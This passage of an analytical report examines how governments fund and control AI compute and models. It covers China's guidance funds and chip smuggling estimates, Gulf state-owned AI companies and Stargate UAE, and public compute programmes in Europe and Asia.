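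In Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), experts said LineShine's top ranking may reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than China's position in AI. Self-sufficiency matters to China because it cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips, and LineShine is good evidence that Chinese engineers can build a very large machine with processors of their own design.

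The TOP500 list also leaves out some Chinese machines. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) trained models of the forces between atoms on LineShine and a second exascale computer, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer. The second machine has about 45,000 accelerators, eight in each of its 5,632 nodes, and may be better suited to AI than LineShine. An exascale machine would rank among the ten fastest on the TOP500, but this one doesn't appear there.

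### How a guidance fund works

China's governments also put money into companies through guidance funds, state investment funds that buy shares in favoured industries. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, describe how the funds usually work:

1. A ministry, province or city sets up the fund as a limited partnership. A government agency is the general partner, which chooses the investments and can veto any of them.
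2. The agency puts in money from taxes and land sales. Limited partners, who supply money without managing it, add the rest. Officials call this "social capital", but much of it comes from state-owned enterprises and state banks.
3. The fund's rules say where it may invest, in which industries and in companies at what stage. Many funds must invest locally, or at least face pressure to.
4. The fund buys shares in companies, or puts money into other funds that do.
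5. If a company succeeds, the fund can sell its shares at a profit. If the company fails, the government shares the loss.

Beraja and colleagues found that 73% of the money went into intermediate funds rather than directly into operating companies. A city official may therefore know which fund the city invested in without having chosen any of the companies that the fund later buys.

Guidance funds became popular partly because a 2014 change in the budget law limited local governments' ability to subsidize companies, according to *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*. Some of the money in the funds probably replaced older support, so the funds' growth overstates the rise in state spending on technology.

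### Estimates of state money

Beraja and colleagues estimate that Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. They combined two commercial investment databases with China's company registration records. Starting with 1,863 government funds, they followed each fund's shareholdings through up to four layers of other funds, until they could trace more than 90% of the money to operating companies. They classed a company as an AI company if its registered description contained words such as "machine learning", "big data", "robotics" or "automation".

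The keywords are so broad that they match about 1.4 million Chinese companies, most of which could not be developing AI models. A factory supplier that mentions automation counts as much as a language-model developer. The data also end in 2023, the year DeepSeek and Moonshot began, so the $184 billion includes little or no funding for these two of the country's leading developers.

The paper also gives $912 billion for all industries, but describes it in one place as money invested and in another as the funds' total capital. The second description fits better, because AI companies received $184 billion, or 23% of the money invested, which implies that about $800 billion was invested in total.

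Government funds tended to choose less proven companies than private funds did. At the time of investment, the privately backed companies had produced three times as much software as the state-backed ones. The state-backed companies then increased their output by around 500%, faster than the privately backed ones, though a high percentage is easier to reach from a low starting point. When both kinds of fund invested in the same company, the government fund invested first about 71% of the time.

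The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, registered capital of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The Ministry of Finance and the large state banks are among its main shareholders. The fund invests mainly in chip factories and their suppliers, so it supports AI developers only indirectly. A separate national AI fund started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion).

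Registered capital is the amount shareholders have promised to pay in, which they can do over several years. Announced fund sizes also exceed actual spending for other reasons, such as a local government failing to find enough partners to meet its target. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* attributes some of the gap between plans and results to competing interests, with the central government pursuing geopolitical aims, local leaders seeking promotion and private investors seeking profits.

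Adding up announced fund sizes also counts some money twice. Suppose a national fund of 10 billion yuan puts 3 billion into a provincial fund whose announced size is also 10 billion. The announcements total 20 billion yuan, but only 17 billion exists, and companies may not have received any of it yet.

### Why private-investment figures miss state money

Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* puts private investment in Chinese AI at $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. Stanford HAI cautions that private figures probably understate China's total spending because they can leave out guidance funds. If government funds had invested their $184 billion evenly from 2015 to mid-2023, the annual amount would have been about $22 billion, nearly twice the 2025 private figure. The two figures rely on different definitions of AI companies, so the comparison shows only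 that the omitted government funding could be large.

State money also enters through funds that look private. In KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, a partner at the investment firm Lighthouse Capital says state-backed partners' share of the money in Chinese-currency funds rose from 20% in 2014 to 41% in 2023. A database would normally label such a fund's purchase as private investment. The $12.4 billion may therefore leave out some state money and count some as private.

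The 23-to-1 ratio between American and Chinese private investment also leaves out what companies spend from their own profits. Alibaba's infrastructure plan alone comes to more than $17 billion a year. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and it took no outside investors in its first two years. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to the gap in what the two countries' developers can spend.

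Subsidies are even harder to count, because companies can receive them without selling shares to the state. Local governments have issued vouchers that pay part of a company's computing bill, and in November 2025 China began to cut electricity costs by up to half for data centres that use domestic chips, according to The Strategist.

### Golden shares and control over research

The state can influence a company through a golden share, a small shareholding with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. ByteDance owns the video app Douyin and builds AI models. In 2023 another state-backed investor took 1% of an Alibaba digital media subsidiary. Both subsidiaries publish content, so the state probably wanted the stakes more for censorship than for AI research.

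Ordinary state shareholdings are larger but usually carry less power. In March 2025 investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan, or $250 million, into Zhipu. A city that invests in an AI company often wants it to open an office and hire local staff. The investment gives the city some influence over where the company grows, but three separate cities are unlikely to dictate how it trains its models.

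Some observers argue that the state in effect holds all Chinese AI companies, whoever owns the shares. They have a good case on state access. China's intelligence law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and a company would find it very hard to refuse. Companies must also register public AI services with regulators, and had registered 748 by the end of 2025, according to Global Times.

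The state can also overrule companies' technical choices. After the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips because they were faster and had better software, but the government wanted a market for domestic chips.

DeepSeek's research looks much more independent. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by 2021, before language models were a national priority. Liang said in a 2024 interview that one of DeepSeek's main inventions, a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it writes an answer, began with a young researcher's own interest. Liang founded the company he is describing, but its published papers contain many ideas that no government plan had called for.

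Press reports in August 2025 said that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The attempt ran into technical problems, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. If the reports are right, the state could make DeepSeek try training on Huawei chips but did not force it to continue when the attempt failed.

The Chinese state has strong powers to block what AI companies do and probably to obtain what they have built. There is only weak evidence that it chooses their research. Its role in choosing research could grow quickly if it came to see frontier models mainly as a military asset, because it would not need new laws or a majority stake to give orders.

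### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling makes China's total compute much more uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's compute.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). One American indictment alleges the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100e.

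The other estimate started from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found by the number of chips a typical seller handles, then allowed for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median estimate was about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both depend heavily on a guess about how much investigators miss. Epoch AI considered detection rates between 10% and 80%.

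China's official totals may include smuggled chips, since selling them is legal inside the country. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025, or about 1.9 million including smuggled chips. The official total for that date converts to 1.6 million, which is between the two and so doesn't show whether smuggled chips are counted. If they aren't, and private companies own nearly all of them, the state's share would fall from about 20% to about 15%.

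Epoch AI's ownership figures and its smuggling estimate both exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. American export rules generally permit such rentals, subject to sanctions checks and limits on how customers use the chips. Renting can also be hard to distinguish from smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators suspect that some of the rest went to China.

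Private companies probably do most of the renting abroad, because Chinese ministries have good reason not to send sensitive data to foreign data centres. Counting rented chips would therefore lower the state's share of the compute that Chinese organisations use. The Chinese government would also have less control over those chips than over chips in China. It could order a company to stop renting in Malaysia, but it could not requisition the machines, and the US government could end the rentals by changing its export rules.

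## State-owned AI companies in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia work through only a few AI companies, while the Chinese state is involved in thousands. Senior members of the ruling families chair the largest of the Gulf companies, which can commit tens of billions of dollars to AI without approval from a parliament or public shareholders. But they depend on American chips, and the US government decides which of them may buy the best ones.

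### Who owns and directs them

| Body | Owner | Who directs it | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) | Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls it; Mubadala and Microsoft hold stakes | Sheikh Tahnoun, chairman | Data centres, cloud services, models |
| MGX (UAE) | Founded by Mubadala and G42 | Sheikh Tahnoun, chairman | Invests in AI companies and data centres |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Abu Dhabi government | The government's Advanced Technology Research Council | Falcon models |
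| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, or MBZUAI (UAE) | Founded and funded by Abu Dhabi | Trustees chaired by Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of Mubadala | K2 Think models |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | The Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who also chairs the fund | Data centres, Arabic models |

Mubadala is an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund with about $385 billion in assets across all industries, according to UA.News' *从石油到人工智能* (2026).

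G42, the UAE's main AI company, may not be state-owned in the strict sense. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes it as controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He could own shares as a private person, but as national security adviser and G42's chair, he would hardly need a government share with special voting rights to influence the company.

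The same few people also represent the companies abroad. In June 2026, Al Mubarak led a delegation to Washington that met the vice president and the commerce secretary. During the visit, officials gave an update on Abu Dhabi's planned AI campus.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and got a seat on its board. The Next Web reports that G42 removed its Huawei equipment as part of the deal. American officials had long worried about G42's links with China. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) cites a Financial Times report about a 2022 US intelligence assessment, which found that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that later helped improve Chinese missiles. G42 calls the allegation "false and defamatory".

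### Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres near Abu Dhabi, and Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt.

G42 leads the construction of the Stargate UAE computing cluster. One of its contractors, ALEC, belongs to Dubai's state investment company. When the partners announced the project in May 2025, they said OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. Inc. Arabia says G42 is building the cluster for OpenAI, so a state-backed company provides the infrastructure and an American developer is its main user.

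The first gigawatt will cost about $30 billion. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives a similar figure for the whole 5 GW campus, but that can't be right if it includes the chips. The hardware for one gigawatt would cost about $30 billion at Abilene's density of 864 H100e per megawatt and the price xAI paid for Colossus. How the partners split the cost is not public. Mubadala alone could cover the $30 billion with about 8% of its assets.

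State companies also supply the electricity. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) calculates that one gigawatt running at full load would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres use now. The full campus would raise national consumption by a quarter. State-backed utilities are building a 1 GW gas plant for data centres and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should deliver another gigawatt around the clock from 2027. The Emirati state plans the power plants, the grid and much of the demand together, whereas a developer in the United States can wait years for a grid connection.

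It isn't clear that any of Stargate UAE is running. In February 2026 ALEC said the structures for the first 200 megawatts (MW) were up and mechanical and electrical work was under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. In May the UAE's ambassador in Washington said this capacity would come online "very soon". Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that in June officials promised 500 MW by the end of the year, but most other accounts give 200. On 27 October The National still expected the first 200 MW by the end of the year but said progress was unclear. By late October, therefore, nobody had publicly confirmed any running capacity, though G42 said work was going to plan, and it could have switched on some chips without announcing it.

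At Abilene's computing capacity per megawatt, 200 MW would support about 170,000 H100e. That is 1.7 times the capacity of the US Department of Energy's four main machines, and about a tenth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The whole campus would hold about 4.3 million H100e, more than China's official total for September 2026.

War has made the 5 GW plan doubtful. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan, and four of them expected a network of smaller data centres instead of a single campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains.

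Spreading the chips out would make them harder to destroy, but they would then be better suited to running finished models than to training large ones, as China's scattered local centres are. The new plan is therefore a better fit for a country that runs other people's models than for one that wants to train its own.

### What Washington allows

The United States relaxed its chip rules for the UAE in July 2026. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the rule, which still requires a licence for advanced AI chips unless the recipient and all the end users are on an approved list:

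| Approved to receive advanced chips without a licence | Expiry date |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | None |

The approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors. A ministry could buy a cluster, but it couldn't hire a state company to receive the chips unless that company had its own approval. Other companies can apply for approval, and the US commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. MGX still needs licences, but the Commerce Department says it intends to view the company's applications favourably.

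G42 and Core42 must become American companies by the April deadline or apply again. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, says that G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American firms. If the sale went ahead, the buildings of the Emirates' largest AI company would stay in the country, but the Emirates might lose control of the company.

The US government also wants to monitor the chips after delivery. G42 has built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which consists of security controls and monitoring that American officials helped to specify. In April 2026 the State Department promised continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The UAE had already agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest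 in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

### Chips delivered

Chip deals announced in the Gulf cover far more chips than have been confirmed as delivered. The conversions below count each GB300, a recent Nvidia Blackwell chip, as 2.5 H100e.

| Recipient | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | About 6,800 | Delivered by November 2025 |
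| UAE, recipient not named | A "first batch" from Nvidia | Not disclosed | Delivered by 8 May 2026 |
| G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | About 88,000 | Approved in November 2025 |
| Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s | About 88,000 | Approved in November 2025 |
| Humain | 18,000 GB300s | About 45,000 | Planned first phase, announced in 2025 |

Humain's two rows overlap, because the approval would cover the planned first phase.

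The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reports the May delivery based on a statement by the UAE's ambassador. He must have meant the first shipment under the new agreement with the United States, since Microsoft already had chips in the country. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) connects the delivery to the November approval, so the chips probably went to G42.

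Even all 35,000 chips would use only about half of the first 200 MW. The July rule removed the need for further licences, at least until April, so G42 is now limited by how many chips Nvidia can supply and how many the buildings can hold.

Saudi Arabia received some AI chips before the Nvidia deals. In December 2024 the American company Groq switched on a cluster in Dammam with Aramco's digital arm, but Groq's chips run finished models and aren't meant for training. Humain's agreement with Nvidia is for up to 500 MW of data centres over five years.

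The best-documented delivery went to an American company, and American companies may have been meant to get most of the chips from the start. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. If the chips were Blackwells, G42 would still get about 250,000 H100e a year, more than five times El Capitan's capacity.

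### The models

The Gulf was closest to the frontier in 2023, when the Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B with nearly a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The institute then turned to smaller models, and its largest Falcon model of 2025 had 34 billion parameters.

MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think in September 2025. They built it on a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba, so a Chinese company had already done the most expensive part of the training. MBZUAI and G42 then trained the model further to reason through problems in maths, science and programming. MBZUAI claimed that the result matched much larger open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that the comparison was unfair, partly because K2 Think selected the best of three answers while the other models had one attempt.

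MBZUAI has since trained its own base model, the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2, on about 12 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a little less than the Swiss model Apertus took, a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated total, and a tenth of the mid-2026 threshold for a frontier model. A second version of K2 Think, from January 2026, is built on this base, so the Emirates can now build a reasoning model without using another developer's parameters.

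Core42's Jais and Humain's ALLaM are mainly Arabic models. They can be worth building for a government whose citizens speak Arabic, even if they don't beat GPT-6 Astra at programming. Cabral reports that Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, presents the country's models partly as a service to countries that can't build their own. Al Olama also expects a few models to dominate worldwide.

Abu Dhabi's use of OpenAI's models suggests that its officials rate them above the local ones. In November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's models to plan production and logistics, although it already had a 70-billion-parameter model trained on more than 50 years of company data. The Abu Dhabi government is also working with OpenAI to convert regulations into a form that AI systems can process, starting with food imports. OpenAI is an important business partner, so the state may have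 chosen it for reasons other than quality. But if K2 Think or Falcon were as good as OpenAI's models, the state would have an obvious reason to use its own models for such sensitive work.

### Independent powers or landlords

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, gave the UAE 17.3 points out of 25 in 2026, just short of its top class, "frontier AI power". Its assessment praises the country's progress in deploying AI and building infrastructure, but a country can do both very well with models developed elsewhere. Some people nevertheless see the Gulf states as new holders of frontier capability in their own right.

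Hardware is a better argument for this view. If G42 received all 35,000 of the chips approved in 2025 and ran them at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, it would reach the mid-2026 frontier threshold in about 17 days and match Grok 4's training run in about five and a half months. Humain could do the same with its own allocation. But the Gulf's published models don't show that either company has a team that has trained a model on that scale. Still, a rich state that already employs people who can train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch is in a better position than one that has money but no such team.

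The other view is that the Gulf states finance American firms and provide them with data centres. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and was one of the first investors in Stargate in the United States. In November 2026, funds in the region were reportedly discussing a further $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026, after agreeing to develop a 500 MW data centre there for xAI to use.

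A shareholder gets part of the profits but can't normally demand a copy of the model. A country that hosts the data center has more power in a crisis. The UAE could cut the electricity to the Stargate data center or send in soldiers. It would then hold the chips, but OpenAI could encrypt its models and stop supporting them, and the US government could block new chips and spare parts. The threat would be most useful in a negotiation, and the UAE could probably carry it out only once.

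G42 is both a landlord and a tenant. Its Core42 business rents out computing power, competing with American cloud companies. In May 2026 it also became the main tenant of a 20 MW data centre in Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg Government's *UAE's AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). It operates there under American law, so the capacity expands G42's business but adds little to the UAE's independence.

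On the evidence up to November 2026, "financier and landlord" is the better description of both countries. Their best-known project is mainly for OpenAI, their own models are far behind the leading ones, and the US government can still cut off their supply of chips. The case is stronger for the UAE than for Saudi Arabia, whose data centres are at an earlier stage and whose role could still change depending on the contracts Humain signs.

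The contracts for Stargate UAE would be the best evidence of how much frontier AI capability the UAE holds, because they should specify how much of the computing power G42 or the government may use for its own training runs. A guaranteed fifth would give them about 35,000 H100e in the first 200 MW and 170,000 in the full gigawatt. If the UAE has only a right to buy OpenAI's services, it is a customer that also hosts the data centre.

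A training run would be even stronger evidence. If MBZUAI or the Technology Innovation Institute trained a model with ten times the compute of K2-V2, on chips owned by an Emirati body, and outside testers placed it within a year of the leading models, the landlord description would be incomplete. The UAE's armed forces could also buy a large cluster under their own approval, which has no expiry date, and run it without G42 or an American operator.

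The first test will come after 6 April 2027. If G42 is still under Emirati control then and can still import chips freely, the US government will have accepted an Emirati company as a holder of large-scale computing power. If G42 has to sell a majority stake to keep its chip supply, the UAE will have given up control of its main AI company in return for chips.

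## Public computing and models in Europe and Asia

Governments in Europe and Asia rarely commit money to AI as quickly as the Gulf's ruling families, and they share the computing power they buy among many more users. The public programmes of the European Union, Britain, India, South Korea and Japan together offer roughly 113,000 H100e. That is slightly more than the US Department of Energy's four main machines have, but less than a fifth of what SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025.

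| Programme | Money committed | Spent or budgeted so far | H100e available | Who owns the chips | Who may use them | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | About €10 billion, 2021–27 | €1.2 billion for buying machines | 37,000 | The EU's supercomputing body and host countries | Researchers, companies, public bodies | EuroLLM, TildeOpen |
| Britain | Over £1 billion by 2030 | About £300 million | 6,000 | Public funders and universities | Researchers, small companies | A Welsh adaptation of an Nvidia model |
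| India | ₹104 billion over five years | About ₹10 billion by March 2026 | Up to 38,000 | Private cloud companies | Start-ups, researchers, students, agencies | Sarvam 105B, Param2 |
| South Korea | ₩3.5 trillion for chips, 2025–26 | ₩1.5 trillion | 26,000 | The state pays, companies host | Contest teams, universities, start-ups | A.X K1, K-EXAONE, Solar Open |
| Japan | About $1 billion | No single total | 6,000 (ABCI only) | A national institute, plus subsidised companies | Researchers and companies, for a fee | LLM-jp-3, PLaMo |

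The sums cover different things. The EU's total includes machines for climate and physics simulation, India's also covers datasets and training courses, and South Korea's covers only chips. Japan's excludes about ¥1 trillion that the government planned to give a new domestic AI company over five years, according to press reports in December 2025.

### The EU's own machines

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers with money from the EU and the countries that host them. Its *AI Factories Update* (2026) lists 30,324 AI chips in operation that January, many of them old. Leonardo, in Italy, has 13,824 chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, which Epoch AI rates at about a third of an H100. Applying a similar discount to the AMD chips in Finland's LUMI and counting the 4,480 H100s in Spain's MareNostrum 5 in full gives a total of about 13,000 H100 equivalents for the 30,324 chips.

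JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, nearly triples that. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). Each GH200 combines one H100 with an ordinary processor, as ECMWF's *Reaching JUPITER* explains, so the machine counts as about 24,000 H100e. The EU and Germany split the €500 million cost equally, according to ITPro's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer, Jupiter, is now live*. ITdaily's *European Jupiter Supercomputer Inaugurated with Exascale Performance* says the price includes six years of operation.

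EuroHPC has also chosen 19 sites as "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with data, training and technical support. In early 2026, most were still waiting for their new machines and several were offering older ones. Converge Digest reports Nvidia's chip counts for three of the new systems: more than 8,000 in Italy, more than 850 at HammerHAI in Germany and 400 in Sweden. Nvidia's advertised speeds appear to rely on the same zero-skipping shortcut as its figure for Solstice. Without it, the three systems would add about 24,000 H100e. HammerHAI was due to start in the second half of 2026, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

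Many projects share Europe's public supercomputers. Between December 2021 and January 2026, EuroHPC awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects. The average award was about 62,000 node-hours, equivalent to running seven servers for a year. Training a model like Apertus would take roughly 1.1 million node-hours on servers with four GH200s each. Applicants for the largest scientific allocations wait about six months for peer review, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), but requests for AI projects take about a month.

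The resulting models are small. A group of European universities and companies trained EuroLLM-22B on MareNostrum 5, using about four trillion tokens. The usual formula puts the training compute at 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twelfth of what Apertus took. The Latvian company Tilde trained its 30-billion-parameter TildeOpen on LUMI, mainly to serve smaller European languages.

### Gigafactories, where the state is a customer

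The EU wants up to seven "gigafactories", much larger than its existing machines, and has chosen to buy computing time on them instead of buying the hardware. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists a minimum of 75,000 AI chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three. If all 600,000 chips were recent Blackwells, they would provide the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, almost as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

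Private consortia would build and own the sites. The EU and participating countries would act as an "anchor customer" by promising in advance to buy some of the computing time, and these guaranteed payments would make it easier to borrow the rest of the money. EuroHPC JU expects more than €20 billion of private money (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU will pay at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and national governments must contribute at least as much.

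Much of the public money is uncertain. The EU would contribute up to €500 million for each smaller site and €1 billion for each larger one, for a maximum of €5 billion in total. Only €1 billion of that is firm, and the rest depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico, reports that 18 of the 27 member states had pledged about €3 billion by the end of July 2026. They would need at least €2 billion more to match the EU's full share. The Dutch government said in March that its budget had no room for the commitment.

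Bidders have been slow too. The original deadline was 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved it to 3 December, having received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline proves little, since companies usually submit large tenders at the last moment. Two more extensions followed. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders in one category until 4 February 2027, so that governments can finish their budgets. Bidders in the other category, including a Spanish consortium with Telefónica and Banco Santander, have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

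Companies are interested in the money. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists several consortia, though it describes Deutsche Telekom as wary of the economics. Industry sources in Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* doubt that enough European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also object to a requirement to split capacity equally between training and running models, because they estimate that current demand is about 30% for training and 70% for running.

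### Britain and Japan

Britain and Japan used to be among the leading supercomputing powers, but Pilz and colleagues find that they now play marginal roles in AI supercomputers. Britain's main public AI machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 GH200 chips and cost about £225 million. It is part of the AI Research Resource, which gives academics and small companies free computing time. The resource also includes Dawn, an older machine at Cambridge that adds fewer than 1,000 H100e, and a planned upgrade there could add more. The government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. If that target is measured in H100e, the resource would grow to about 120,000, half the size of one large gigafactory.

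Britain has not tried to build a national general-purpose model. Researchers used Isambard-AI to adapt one of Nvidia's open models to Welsh, which takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. The British government, through its AI Security Institute, has put more effort into testing other developers' models.

Japan owns a public supercomputer and subsidises private ones. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists 6,128 Nvidia H200s in ABCI 3.0, which a national research institute opened to users in January 2025. That is about 6,100 H100e, because an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100. The economy ministry has also helped pay for chips at companies such as SoftBank and Sakura Internet, and the GENIAC scheme subsidises computing time for Japanese developers.

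GENIAC supported both PLaMo, from the private company Preferred Networks, and LLM-jp-3, from a group led by the publicly funded National Institute of Informatics. The largest LLM-jp-3 model has 172 billion parameters, nearly as many as Falcon 180B, but the group trained it on only about two trillion tokens. That gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of Apertus's total. Japan's ¥1 trillion plan would be much bigger, but a company would be in charge of the model.

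### India and South Korea

India's government owns few of the chips in its programme. Cloud companies offer their chips at approved prices through a government portal. The IndiaAI Mission pays up to 40% of the bill for eligible users, who then pay around ₹65 ($0.75) an hour. Prabhakar and colleagues report that companies had put more than 38,000 chips on the portal by March 2026. Some are weaker than an H100 and some are stronger, so counting them as 38,000 H100e is only a rough conversion. A listed chip may also be in use by other customers or idle.

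India has set aside ₹46 billion for computing. If users rented all 38,000 chips for a full year, the government's 40% subsidy would cost about ₹14 billion, so the budget would last about three years. The government gave the start-up Sarvam AI access to 4,096 H100s for six months, and in February 2026 the company released a model with 105 billion parameters. BharatGen, a university-led project, built the smaller Param2. Both teams gave priority to Indian languages.

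The South Korean government has bought chips and put them in companies' data centres. Its first order, in 2025, was for 10,080 Blackwells and 3,056 H200s, or about 26,000 H100e. Naver, Kakao and NHN run the chips and may keep some of the capacity for their own use. Of the more than 260,000 Nvidia chips in the country's widely reported plan, about 50,000 are for the government and the rest are for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver.

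South Korea's government lends some of its chips to teams competing to build a "sovereign" model. It chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages until two were left. Teams had to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 the government eliminated Naver, which had reused part of an Alibaba model, and the AI arm of the games company NC. SK Telecom, one of the three remaining teams, had built A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters. Only about 33 billion of these are active for each token, so training on ten trillion tokens took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 4% of the mid-2026 threshold for a frontier model.

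South Korea's contest has probably given it the strongest models of the five programmes, but the state doesn't own them. Companies such as SK Telecom and LG designed the models, employ the researchers and can sell the results. The government pays part of the cost and can withdraw its funding.

### Apertus, built by public institutions

Public institutions alone built Switzerland's Apertus model. EPFL and ETH Zurich, the two federal technical universities, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano and trained it on the centre's Alps supercomputer. The main training run would take about 45 days on 4,096 of Alps's GH200 chips at 40% of peak speed. Renting the same computing at $2.50 per chip per hour would cost $11 million, a small sum for a national project, though it leaves out salaries and failed experiments.

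The Swiss team released versions of the model with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters under a licence that allows commercial use. The code and data scripts are also public, so outsiders can check what the model learned from, which matters to a hospital or court that has to justify its choice of software. The team wanted a model that complied with European data and copyright rules and served languages such as Romansh and Swiss German, which commercial developers have little reason to cover.

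Apertus is evidence that a public team can train a large model without a company in charge. It is weaker evidence that such a team could reach the frontier, because its Swiss developers did not try to.

### Mistral, a company with state backing

Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models. The French state owns a minority stake through Bpifrance, a public investment bank that has taken part in Mistral's funding rounds. Neither Mistral nor Bpifrance seems to have published the size of the stake. The Dutch company ASML became the largest outside shareholder in September 2025 by investing €1.3 billion for about 11%. The state is not publicly known to hold a golden share, so its formal control is probably slight.

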